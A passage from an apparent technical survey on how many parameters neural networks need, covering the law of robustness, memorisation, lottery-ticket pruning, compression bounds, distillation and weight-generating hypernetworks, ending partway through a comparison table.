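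**Does the law describe real networks?** Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Because the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives a prediction of 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments, robust networks became accurate at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, and the tenfold range for the dimension makes agreement easier. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the same reasoning predicts 10 to 100 billion parameters.

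The law is less informative about language models. Bubeck and Sellke point out that it doesn't apply if training stops before the network starts fitting noise. In the scaling-law example above, a model of Chinchilla's size had a predicted loss of 2.025, of which the unpredictability of the text accounted for only 1.87. A model that sees most of its text once has a similar loss on its training data and on new text, so its training loss doesn't fall below the noise level.

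**Relaxing the assumptions.** The isoperimetry assumption is important. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound of only √(n/p) for arbitrary data, which would allow a smooth fit with about n parameters. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) covers data with more extreme values than isoperimetry allows. The original bound still holds when the parameter count times a logarithmic factor is at most 61 times the number of points. Beyond that the bound weakens, and for some data this is unavoidable. In high dimensions, the weaker bound requires about n·√d parameters for a smooth fit instead of n·d.

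The limit on parameter size is also necessary in general, since Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks can't violate it this way. The bound depends on the number of distinct boundaries where the function's slope changes, however the network stores its weights, so weight sharing and low-rank layers don't get around it by themselves. But unlike Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which limits the code, Shmalo's limits the network that runs, so a short code could still satisfy it by generating a wide network with many boundaries.

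The choice of which weights to keep can also carry information about the data. *No Free Prune* (2024) proves a version of the law for networks from which training has removed most weights. It counts this information in addition to the remaining parameters. Such a network can therefore have a larger effective capacity than its remaining weights alone would give it.

A weaker form of robustness requires fewer parameters. Kim and colleagues require only that the answer stay the same within a small ball around each training point. If the ball is tiny compared with the gap between differently labelled points, √N parameters are still enough, apart from logarithmic factors. The required number of parameters grows with the size of the ball.

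### Memorising rare examples

Noise is useless for prediction, but *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a network can't always ignore it when examples are rare. The paper treats a dataset as a mixture of many subgroups, such as different bird species photographed from different angles. Many subgroups are so rare that the training set contains only one example of each. Some of these subgroups will almost never appear again, but others are common enough to affect accuracy. The network can't tell which from a single example, so the best strategy is to memorise the labels of all of them.

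Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. The best possible error is about 15% for ten equally common classes, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. Feldman concludes that any limit on memorisation, including model compression, can reduce accuracy, especially for rare groups.

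*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports this pattern in photographs. The experiment used a version of ImageNet with few training images for some classes and added a penalty that suppresses memorisation. The network then failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images, while results for larger classes sometimes improved. However, the penalty was very strong and may have suppressed other kinds of learning too. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation also helps by letting a model combine rare examples to handle new cases.

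Memorising a label can take little space, since a choice among ten classes contains only 3.3 bits. But *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which a learner must store nearly entire examples. In one of them, each example is a string of bits that belongs to a group. Strings in the same group share fixed values at a few positions, and their other bits are random. A learner that has seen only one string from a group can't tell which bits are fixed, so it has to store most of them.

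With n examples, any learner with close to the best possible accuracy must store a number of bits proportional to n·d. This holds for every training algorithm and model, including a generated network, because a code can't contain more information than its length in bits. Most of this information is irrelevant to the task.

More data reduces this requirement. Two strings from the same group agree by chance at only about half of the random positions, so a second example rules out the rest. With d = 1,000, only about two misleading positions remain after ten examples. The learner can then store a short list of the positions that matter. Brown and colleagues show that the model size needed for a given accuracy falls gradually from about n₀·d bits to about n₀·log n₀·log d bits as examples are added, where n₀ is the smallest number of examples that allows this accuracy.

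Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculate how fast the memorisation requirement falls with more examples in tasks where the learner must recognise members of one group. If the groups are normally distributed clouds of points, a learner must memorise about d/n bits of irrelevant information, where n is now the number of examples from the group, so ten examples require a tenth as much memorisation as one. For bit strings with a few fixed positions, the requirement falls much faster, roughly as d/2^(2n). Simple algorithms nearly achieve these minimums, so extra data can replace stored information.

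Other tasks may not require memorisation. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) studies convex problems, such as linear regression, in which the loss has a single valley. For any learner that memorises its training data, the paper constructs another that generalises comparably well without memorising. It does this by projecting the learner's parameters onto fewer dimensions and rounding them, which is a kind of compressed encoding. The memorisation result does not cover the training of deep networks, which is not a convex problem.

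## Why train a large network if it can be shrunk afterwards?

Engineers routinely compress deep networks after training. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, note that pruning can remove more than 90% of a network's weights without reducing its accuracy, and ask why anyone trains the large network. The usual answer was that the pruned network learns more slowly and ends up less accurate when trained from scratch. If so, a network needs its extra parameters during training but not afterwards.

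Pruning sets some weights permanently to zero, usually those already closest to zero, because they change a neuron's sum the least. In the standard procedure, a researcher trains the full network, prunes it, and then fine-tunes it by training the remaining weights a little longer to recover lost accuracy. Repeating the cycle and removing a few weights each time preserves more accuracy than removing the same number all at once.

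Pruning reduces the file size by less than the weight count because the file must also store the positions of the remaining weights. For a million weights at 16 bits each, removing 90% leaves 1.6 million bits of weights plus at least 470,000 bits for their positions, so the file is about an eighth of its original size instead of a tenth. Computation time may not fall at all, since most chips take as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. Structured pruning avoids both problems by removing whole channels, which are groups of neurons that apply the same filter across an image.

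### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin tested whether the small network could have learned the task alone:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train it and remove about 20% of the weights, choosing those closest to zero.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
4. Train this smaller network, and repeat from step 2 to shrink it further.

Frankle and Carbin's simplest network had 266,000 weights and classified MNIST digits. When pruned to 21% of its weights, it reached its lowest validation loss in 38% fewer training steps than the full network. When pruned to 3.6%, or fewer than 10,000 weights, it performed as well as the full network. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its starting values happened to suit the task.

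When Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but drew new random starting values, the network with 21% of its weights took 2.5 times as long to reach its lowest loss and was half a percentage point less accurate. A small network can therefore both learn and store this solution, but only with the right connections and starting values. Finding the smallest tickets took about fifteen rounds of training, so the method helps explain large networks but does not reduce the computation needed for training.

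The original procedure failed on larger problems. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues pruned ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. When reset to its starting weights and retrained, the subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, which was 2.4 points below the full network and only slightly above the 73.4% it reached with new random weights. It matched the full network only when they reset the weights to their values from 5.5% of the way through training.

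To find out why, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of each subnetwork on the same examples in different orders, then tested networks with weights on the straight line between the two results. If the error stayed low along the line, both copies had reached the same valley of the loss. The very sparse subnetworks reached full accuracy only when they passed this test. On ImageNet, they passed only when they started with the full network's weights from after the first few per cent of training, so the full network seems to be most useful early on, before the valley is determined. However, Frankle and colleagues still had to train the full network to completion to choose which connections to keep.

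Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, questioned whether earlier comparisons had trained the small networks enough. A small network needs less computation per example, so they trained theirs from random weights for longer, using up to as much computation as was spent on the large network. The table gives some of their ImageNet results.

| Network | Removed | Full network | Pruned and fine-tuned | Pruned shape, random weights |
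|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Whole channels | 73.3% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| VGG-16 | 60% of single weights | 73.4% | 73.6% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 60% of single weights | 76.2% | 76.1% | 74.9% |

With structured pruning, small networks trained from random weights usually performed as well as the fine-tuned ones or better. In these cases, the large network contributed at most the number of channels to use in each layer. For some VGG networks, a network with these channel counts needed only a fifth of the parameters to match one with every layer narrowed equally. For ResNets, the channel counts found by pruning were often no better than equal narrowing.

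Liu and colleagues also found that winning tickets' advantage depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They removed 95% of VGG-16's weights and trained the rest on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At a low learning rate, the ticket reached 92.6% accuracy and random starting weights reached 91.8%. At the usual higher rate, both did better and the gap nearly disappeared (93.2% and 93.1%).

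Later work partly restored the case for training a large network first. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that newer methods, which adjust the weights and the choice of connections together, outperform retraining from random weights. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) finds that fine-tuning generally outperforms such retraining, by a clear margin on ImageNet. The large network's weights seem to matter most when the task is hard and the remaining connections are scattered irregularly.

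### Why extra parameters help

Frankle and Carbin conjecture, but have not tested, that a dense network is easier to train because it contains more possible tickets. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 weights out of 20, but about 848 million ways to choose 10 out of 40. *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling* (2023) proposes that a wide network may also benefit from containing many tickets and averaging their outputs, which cancels some of their errors. Pruning would lose that benefit, because the network needs all of those tickets when it runs.

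Extra parameters often don't increase overfitting, even though they might be expected to. As the parameter count grows, the error on new data may fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. According to *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019), the error peaks where the model can only just fit its training set. At that point, very few functions fit the data, so any wrong labels can distort the whole function. With more parameters, many functions fit equally well, and training can find one that behaves better between the examples.

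The double descent peak is easiest to see under somewhat artificial conditions. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates it with image networks trained for up to 4,000 passes over data with 15% wrong labels. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that the peak weakens when training stops early. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models. A model trained at the Chinchilla ratio probably cannot come close to fitting all its training tokens. Double descent therefore explains why extra parameters can be harmless, but not why language models keep improving with size.

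**Training can favor simple solutions.** Zador's sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 shows why a large model need not learn a complicated function. Of all the five-coefficient polynomials that fit it, the one with the smallest coefficients, measured by the sum of their squares, gives about 10.5 as the next number, close to the 10 given by a straight line. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds this polynomial if every coefficient starts at zero. The training method determines which function a model learns from those its parameter count allows.

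The preference is harder to describe for deep networks, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that the same explanation covers them and linear models, since double descent occurs in both. It adds that, past the double descent peak, larger models can be more compressible than smaller ones with similar training error. If so, parameter count is a poor measure of a trained network's complexity.

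### Many parameters, short description

Compressed size can replace parameter count in a guarantee about new data. If S is the size of the compressed model in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits) and m is the number of independent training examples, then with probability 1 − δ

error rate on new data ≤ training error rate + √((S + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

This is another counting argument, and again the designer must fix the code before seeing the data.

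For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has an error rate at most 21.5 percentage points above its training error. Counting all 266,000 weights of the MNIST network at 16 bits each would give a limit of almost 500 points, which is meaningless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far a language model's loss on new text can exceed its training loss, for models trained at the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. "New text" here means a fresh next token after each context in the training data, not new documents. The bound depends mainly on the number of stored bits per training token, which stays constant if parameters and tokens grow together. In the paper's worked example, the model stores each parameter in 3 bits, and the gap is at most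 about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats and random guessing would give a loss of about 11, so the guarantee is meaningful but loose.

The bound becomes tighter with scale. Larger models lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded to a few bits, and their loss varies less from token to token.

Finzi and colleagues also estimate how much information a model has absorbed, without counting its parameters. Their method uses a hypothetical sender and receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text piece by piece, using the current model to compress each piece, and both then train on that piece. The total message length is the sum of the losses during training. The final model would have compressed the same text into fewer bits, and the difference is a rough upper bound on the information in the model.

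For the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, this estimate of the information grew approximately as the square root of the parameter count, so quadrupling the parameters would only double it. Within the tested range, storing 4 bits per parameter gave a smaller figure, and the estimate would become the smaller of the two only at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The argument also provides no usable file format. Even if a short description of a large model exists, this method finds the model by training all its parameters.

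### Pruning during training

Most of the pruning experiments above used image networks that had nearly stopped improving. Language models keep improving with more data, so a pruned one may look good only because it trained for longer. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues controlled for this in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023), using 160 training runs of image and language Transformers. They removed weights gradually between 25% and 75% of the way through training and compared the pruned models with unpruned ones trained on the same amount of data.

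In the fitted scaling law, pruning lowers the coefficient A but leaves the exponent α unchanged. A model pruned from 400 million weights to 100 million performs like an unpruned model with about 216 million, so pruning still reduces its performance.

In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) propose the explanation that loss depends on the average number of parameters during training. When they replaced the parameter count N in the Chinchilla formula with this average, the formula predicted the loss of models that started with 58 to 468 million parameters to within 0.016 on average. The pruning schedule that Frantar and colleagues used provides a rough check. The table gives all sizes as multiples of the final weight count, with averages calculated from the schedule.

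| Weights removed | Starting size | Average size during training | Ordinary language model with equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 4 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 87.5% | 8 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

The last two columns would agree if the explanation were exact. They nearly agree at 75% sparsity, but at 87.5% the pruned model performs much worse than expected from its average size. At high sparsity, some of the extra parameters apparently contribute little to the final model.

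Jin and colleagues tried over 80 pruning configurations. The best generally spent about a quarter of the computation training the full network, half pruning it gradually, and the last quarter training the remaining weights. Pruning from the start or waiting until halfway through training was usually worse. At 80% sparsity, the final model had half as many parameters as an ordinary model with the same loss and training compute. However, the match in compute depends on hardware that skips every zero, which Jin and colleagues did not have, so their 80% sparse runs could have used up to five times the reported computation.

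Frantar and colleagues found that if training skips every removed weight, a language model with half its weights removed becomes the best choice for its final size at less than three times the Chinchilla amount of training. With no skipping, that point comes at about 70 times the Chinchilla amount. Some chips can accelerate a regular pattern that keeps two of every four weights, and this pattern worked almost as well as removing half the weights freely. Keeping only one in four in a regular pattern brought almost no further gain.

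### Compressing before training

Pruning needs a large network for at least part of training. *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a researcher could shrink a wide layer before training and get almost the same result as training it at full width.

Swapping neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output, so the proof treats the layer as a collection of points, one per neuron, whose coordinates are that neuron's m incoming and outgoing weights. If a layer has very many neurons and their weights are bounded, some points must lie close together. A few of the points in such a cluster can replace the rest if they get larger output weights, chosen to preserve the cluster's average, its average squares and products, and so on up to order k. Since these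 points are close together, the higher-order differences have little effect.

For a fixed m, this method reduces d neurons to a number proportional to (log d)^m, with an error that vanishes as d grows. A loss that falls as a power of the original width could then fall almost exponentially with the compressed width. The same method applies to training examples, which can also be reordered.

The theorem assumes that the output after training is a smooth function of the starting weights, and that the form of this function does not depend on d. The compression rate for deep networks is still an open question. But the main difficulty is the size of m, because matching averages and squares for m-dimensional points can take up to (m + 2)(m + 1)/2 neurons. A neuron with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has m = 2,000, which gives a limit of about 2 million neurons, far more than a layer of such neurons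 normally has.

Wang and colleagues hope that real data have fewer effective dimensions, perhaps about 10 for language. Even 10 may be too many at practical network sizes. For d = 1 million neurons, ignoring constant factors, (log d)^m is about 2,600 with m = 3 effective dimensions but 250 billion with m = 10.

The experiments used functions of only two inputs. A network with 10,000 hidden neurons, compressed to 1,000 before training, followed almost the same loss curve as the original. In another test, compressing d neurons to about 16√d roughly doubled the scaling exponent. These networks used ReLU neurons, which are not smooth, so the method can work somewhat beyond its assumptions. The results make faster-than-power-law scaling a mathematical possibility, but in high dimensions the algorithm is too slow and uses too much memory to test this on a language model.

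### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, the large model, or teacher, assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. The small model, or student, learns to reproduce these probabilities instead of only the token that came next. If a sentence could end with "sofa", "chair" or "floor", the student can learn about all three from one example. Researchers don't agree on why distillation works, but this extra information per example is a plausible reason.

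In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, but if the teacher is too capable, the student can't imitate it well and performs worse.

Distillation was more efficient than direct training only if two conditions held:

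- The student's training tokens or compute stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above it, direct training was at least as good.
- The teacher already existed, or its owner had other uses for it.

The second condition follows from the amount of compute the teacher requires. Suppose a teacher with 7 billion parameters is used to train a student with 1 billion, and both train on 20 tokens per parameter. By the usual estimates, running the teacher over the student's text takes about 2.3 times as much compute as training the student, and training the teacher takes 49 times as much. When Busbridge and colleagues included the compute for training the teacher, they always got a better student by using the same total compute to train it directly.

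Distillation therefore helps a small model approach its limit with less data but doesn't lower the limit. This fits the law of robustness, under which distillation can gain at most a logarithmic factor. Distillation is still very useful to a developer who has already trained a large model and wants several cheap ones.

### Finding a solution and holding it

How many parameters a network can lose after training depends on how much of its capacity the task uses. The MNIST network needed less than 4% of its weights to represent its solution. Language models trained on large amounts of text have much less unused capacity. Pruning them during training has saved about half the parameters at equal loss and equal training compute.

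To find a solution, a language model needs a modest multiple of the parameters it ends up with. In the run where Jin and colleagues removed 80% of the weights, the model started with five times its final number of parameters but averaged only twice the final number over training. Most of the benefit came from parameters that were present early and gradually removed.

Pruning is only one way to compress a network, and another encoding might store the same solution in fewer numbers. But training may not be a reliable test of such an encoding. In the lottery ticket experiments, the same connections succeeded or failed depending on their starting values, so a compressed network that trains badly may still be able to represent a good solution.

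## Can a small code generate the weights of a large network?

A generator computes all of a network's weights from a shorter code, whereas pruning shortens the network's description by deleting weights. The idea comes largely from evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a network and keeps the versions that score best. Unlike gradient descent, this procedure doesn't calculate which way each weight should move, so it becomes very slow for networks with millions of weights. Searching for a short code instead of the weights themselves leaves far fewer numbers to search.

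Kenneth Stanley and colleagues published the best-known early method, HyperNEAT, in 2009. It gives every neuron in the large network coordinates on a grid. A small network takes the coordinates of two neurons as input and outputs the weight of the connection between them. It runs once for every connection. For example, if the small network responds mainly to the distance between the two points, nearby neurons get similar patterns of connections everywhere on the grid. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the small network's weights and adds neurons and connections to it.

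Koutník and colleagues see two drawbacks in using a small network to generate the weights of a large one. Adding a neuron to the small network can abruptly change the large one, which makes gradual improvement difficult. The parts of the small network also have no order of importance, so there is no obvious way to shorten the code by dropping the least important ones. The researchers replaced the small network with a fixed formula that has neither problem.

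### Frequency coding step by step

Any row of N weights can be written as a sum of N cosine waves. The slow waves describe broad trends along the row, and the fast ones add fine detail. If neighbouring weights are similar, a few slow waves are enough, and the code needs to store only their strengths.

1. The code is a short list of coefficients, one for each wave, starting with the slowest.
2. A program writes the coefficients into an otherwise empty matrix of the same size as the weight matrix. It starts in the top-left corner and fills one diagonal after another. All remaining entries are zero, so this frequency matrix is sparse.
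3. An inverse cosine transform, applied to the columns and then to the rows, turns the sparse matrix into a dense matrix of weights.
4. The network runs with these weights like any other. The search algorithm uses its score to choose new coefficients.

For a single row of N weights, the transform is

w_k = (1/√N) · (c₀ + 2 Σ c_n cos[πn(k + ½)/N])

where k runs from 0 to N − 1, and the sum runs over n from 1 to N − 1. Suppose N = 4, c₀ = 2, c₁ = 1 and the other coefficients are zero. The four weights are then 1.92, 1.38, 0.62 and 0.08. With N = 1,000, the same two numbers produce a thousand weights that decline in the same way, on a smaller scale. The order matters, however. The row 1.92, 0.08, 1.38, 0.62 contains the same four weights but needs all four coefficients.

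Koutník and colleagues tested the code on a simulated octopus arm with ten compartments and three muscles in each. A network with 32 neurons and 3,680 weights controls the muscles so that the arm's tip touches a target. Twenty coefficients were enough to generate all the weights. Searching over the coefficients reached a good score after 455 trials on average, more than 11 times faster than searching over the weights directly. The controllers also worked nearly as well from starting positions that the search had not used.

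Much of this compression came from arranging the weights in four-dimensional arrays, which placed the weights for each muscle next to those for the same muscle in adjacent compartments. With an ordinary matrix layout, the search needed 160 coefficients and was only 60% faster than direct search. For a smaller network with 728 weights, a three-dimensional layout gave no advantage. The best layout therefore builds in human knowledge about arms, which Sutton warns against. The length of the code is easier to automate. In one experiment, a program added ten coefficients at a time until the score stopped improving, typically at 30.

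The experiment did not compare the compressed encoding with an ordinary network that had the same number of parameters. Such a comparison would hardly have been possible with 20 parameters, since a single ordinary neuron would need 82 weights to take the arm's state as input. The gain in speed may also be smaller with gradient descent, which calculates a useful direction for every weight at once.

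### Hypernetworks

Ha, Dai and Le (2016), in *Hypernetworks*, used gradient descent to train the generator, which they call a hypernetwork. The training program traces the error back through the generated weights to the generator's parameters, so evolution is unnecessary. In their image networks, each layer has one or more short lists of trained numbers, called embeddings, and a shared hypernetwork turns these into the layer's filters. This is a compromise between giving every layer its own weights and making all layers identical.

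The main difficulty is the size of the generator. If its last step turns 64 internal numbers into a million weights at once, that step alone needs 64 million parameters. HyperNEAT avoids this by producing one weight at a time. Ha and colleagues produced the filters in small blocks and used the same last step for every block.

In a small test on handwritten digits, an embedding of four numbers generated 12,544 weights, and the network reached 99.24% accuracy, compared with 99.28% for an ordinary one. The hypernetwork had 4,240 parameters, though, so the real saving was about threefold. The CIFAR-10 photographs, with image networks of 40 layers, were a harder test:

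| Network | Trained parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, ordinary | 2.236 million | 5.66% |
| Wide, generated | 0.148 million | 7.23% |
| Narrow, ordinary | 0.563 million | 6.73% |
| Narrow, generated | 0.097 million | 8.02% |

The wide network with generated weights has 93% fewer parameters than the ordinary one and makes 28% more errors. Ha and colleagues attribute the extra errors to using one generator for all layers, because different layers extract different features and need different filters.

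The comparison includes no ordinary network with 0.148 million parameters. Extrapolating from the two ordinary networks to that size gives an error of about 8%, so the hypernetwork probably uses its parameters slightly more efficiently, although two points are a weak basis for a trend. But the narrow ordinary network makes fewer errors than the wide generated one and needs only about a quarter of the multiplications.

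Ha and colleagues' language model had more parameters than the ordinary one, although its results are sometimes cited as evidence for compression. Generating a full weight matrix for every character took too much memory, so the hypernetwork only rescaled the rows of an ordinary matrix at each character. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of newspaper text, this model scored 1.265 bits per character with 4.91 million parameters. An ordinary LSTM scored 1.312 with 4.25 million and 1.306 with 6.57 million, so the gain came from weights that change with the context and not simply from a larger model. However, an LSTM with layer normalisation, a standard technique that keeps the neurons' inputs in a similar range, scored 1.267 with only 4.26 million parameters.

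### The genome argument

A newborn animal's brain is a large network built from a short code. A spider can build a web without practice, so its genome must encode the necessary wiring. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the sizes of genomes and brains.

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table of all possible connections between them takes about 90,000 bits, or a few times more with connection strengths. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, so it could list every connection. The human genome holds roughly 10^9 bits, but the cortex has about 10^10 neurons, and listing its wiring would take at least 10^15 bits, about a million times more than the genome holds. Listing only the connections that exist would still take about 260 terabytes, or 2 × 10^15 bits.

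Zador argues from these numbers that the genome contains wiring rules. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can describe a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues call the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck. They suggest that the bottleneck may be an advantage, because only simple and widely useful wiring patterns can pass through it.

This is good evidence that a short code can build a large network with useful abilities. It is much weaker evidence about how many numbers a trained network needs, because the genome describes the brain before most of its learning. An adult's knowledge of names, faces and places, for example, is not in the genome. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. If the genome cannot specify all the wiring, experience has to supply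 the rest, and animals with a tighter bottleneck should depend more on learning after birth.

### Wiring one network with another

Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea with a generator they call a g-network. As in HyperNEAT, it takes two neurons as input and outputs the weight between them, but each neuron has a binary label instead of coordinates. The labels loosely imitate the surface molecules that real neurons use to recognise one another.

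Their MNIST network has 784 inputs, 800 hidden neurons and 636,010 parameters. Each neuron has a ten-digit label. For an input neuron, five digits give its pixel's column and five give the row, while the hidden neurons are numbered. One g-network, with 951 parameters, generates the first layer's 627,200 weights. Its input is the 20 digits labeling the two neurons that a weight connects, and it computes that weight through layers of 30 and 10 neurons. A second g-network of the same size generates the output layer's weights, and a tiny third one generates the hidden neurons' biases, which are constants added to their sums. With the ten output biases stored directly, the total is 1,973 parameters, 322 times fewer than the full network has.

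The labels come from numbering the neurons, so they need no training or storage, and their length grows very slowly. A million neurons need only 20 binary digits each. Shuvaev and colleagues conclude that the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But that is the minimum size for addressing every connection, and producing a useful set of weights may need a much larger g-network. The counting bound still limits how many different networks the code can produce.

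Training alternates between the full network and the g-networks. In each round, the full network starts from the generated weights and trains on 10,000 images, with every weight free to change. The g-networks train to reproduce the new weights as closely as they can, then generate a complete set of weights for the next round. After 500 rounds, the full network has settled on weights that solve the task and are easy for the g-networks to generate.

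This procedure can exploit symmetries in a network's weights, such as the freedom to reorder hidden neurons, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The g-network needs to be able to reproduce only one of the equivalent weight settings, and repeated rounds can move the full network towards it.

For CIFAR-10, Shuvaev and colleagues used a nine-layer network. Untrained g-networks produced weights too poor for such a deep network to learn from, so the team blended the generated weights with the trained ones. The share of trained weights began near 100% and shrank by a factor of e every 20 rounds, so after 100 rounds it was below 1%.

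The table shows accuracy immediately after the g-networks generated the weights, with no further training.

| Task | Trained parameters | Compression | Accuracy when generated | Full network, trained normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

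These large reductions also raise the error rate substantially. The generated MNIST network makes about three times as many errors as the full one, and the best generated CIFAR-10 network makes more than twice as many. On MNIST, shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to the 10% expected from guessing, so the g-networks had learned specific connections and not just a suitable range of weights.

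In BeamRider, a video game about shooting down enemy ships, a network with 3.3 million parameters kept nearly all of its score after 492-fold compression. It did well even at about 3,500-fold, which leaves fewer than 1,000 parameters. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because a random network already scores about half as much as a normally trained one.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged animal has to run forward as fast as possible. Normally trained networks often made it tumble or slide on its back. Networks generated with 4.9-fold compression made it run in the usual way from the start. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by 50%, the generated networks adapted faster than the uncompressed ones, whose odd movements no longer worked. The compression seems to have excluded solutions that depended on peculiarities of the simulation. However, the uncompressed network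 had only 6,092 parameters, and the averages come from four training runs.

**Transfer to new tasks.** If the bottleneck keeps only widely useful patterns, generated weights should help with related tasks. The results were mixed:

- Shuvaev and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 weights as a starting point for recognising photographs of house numbers. The generated weights worked as well as the uncompressed ones, and both reduced training from about 20 passes over the data to one.
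- When they transferred only the first layer, the generated weights were better. The network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed layer.
- Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights.
- Generated MNIST weights did not help a network recognise clothing in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of the same format. It learned slightly more slowly than a random network, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

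Early layers of image networks detect simple features such as edges, which most pictures contain, while later layers detect features more specific to the task. The g-networks apparently preserve existing general features but do not make specific features general. They did not improve learning on the original task. On CIFAR-10, a generated network began with higher accuracy but then followed the same curve as an ordinary network that had reached that accuracy by training.

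### What the bottleneck was compared with

The full network trains inside the loop, with all its weights free to change. On CIFAR-10 it makes ten passes over the data in each of 500 rounds, or 5,000 in total. The experiment therefore shows that a small code can store a working network, but it gives little evidence about whether training could find that network by adjusting only the code. The method saves neither memory nor computation during training.

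Shuvaev and colleagues compared the generated networks with randomly initialised, shuffled and uncompressed ones, but their main experiments do not include an ordinary network with as few parameters as the g-networks. For MNIST, a dense network of that size would probably have done worse, because each hidden neuron needs 795 parameters and a budget of 1,973 allows only two. A small convolutional network would be a much stronger baseline, since it also exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels. The control would have been easy for HalfCheetah, where the compressed version has about 1,240 parameters, enough for an ordinary network with a hidden layer of 40 to 50 neurons. The published results do not rule out that such a network would perform just as well.

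*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) removed the first limitation. Its generator learns directly from the errors on the task, so the weights it generates are never trained separately. The task is to read a stream of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones among the last n digits is odd, for every n up to some maximum. The network is a chain of identical modules, and each additional module handles a sequence one digit longer. The generator produces only the links between successive modules.

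For modules of 80 neurons and sequences of up to 40 digits, direct training sets about 240,000 links. The generator, including its embeddings, has roughly 3,000 parameters and reached the same 98% accuracy. For modules of 20 neurons, direct training sets only about 15,000 links, so the saving is much smaller. Hamidi and colleagues also found that some generators took a long time to begin learning, depending on their random starting weights, which affected direct training much less.

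In their experiments, direct training produced link weights that were almost unrelated across modules, with average correlations of 0.05 to 0.14. With the generator, the correlations were 0.67 to 0.90. The same task therefore had a highly regular solution that ordinary training did not find, so irregular weights in a trained network are not evidence that its task requires them. But exact repetition was not enough, because an earlier attempt to copy the same links to every module had failed.

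This experiment also did not test a smaller ordinary network. Its task is unusually regular because every module does nearly the same thing, whereas text contains much more that does not follow a rule.

### A matched comparison on text

Irie and Schmidhuber compared compressed networks with ordinary small ones, which most of these experiments did not do. They trained the frequency coefficients of a three-layer LSTM by gradient descent from the start, and their ordinary small networks were LSTMs with narrower layers. The table adds their results at other sizes, again in bits per character on Wikipedia text.

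| Trained parameters | Frequency-coded | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| 47.0 million | – | 1.29 |
| 23.7 million | 1.33 | – |
| 9.5 million | 1.40 | – |
| 4.8 million | 1.44 | 1.47 |
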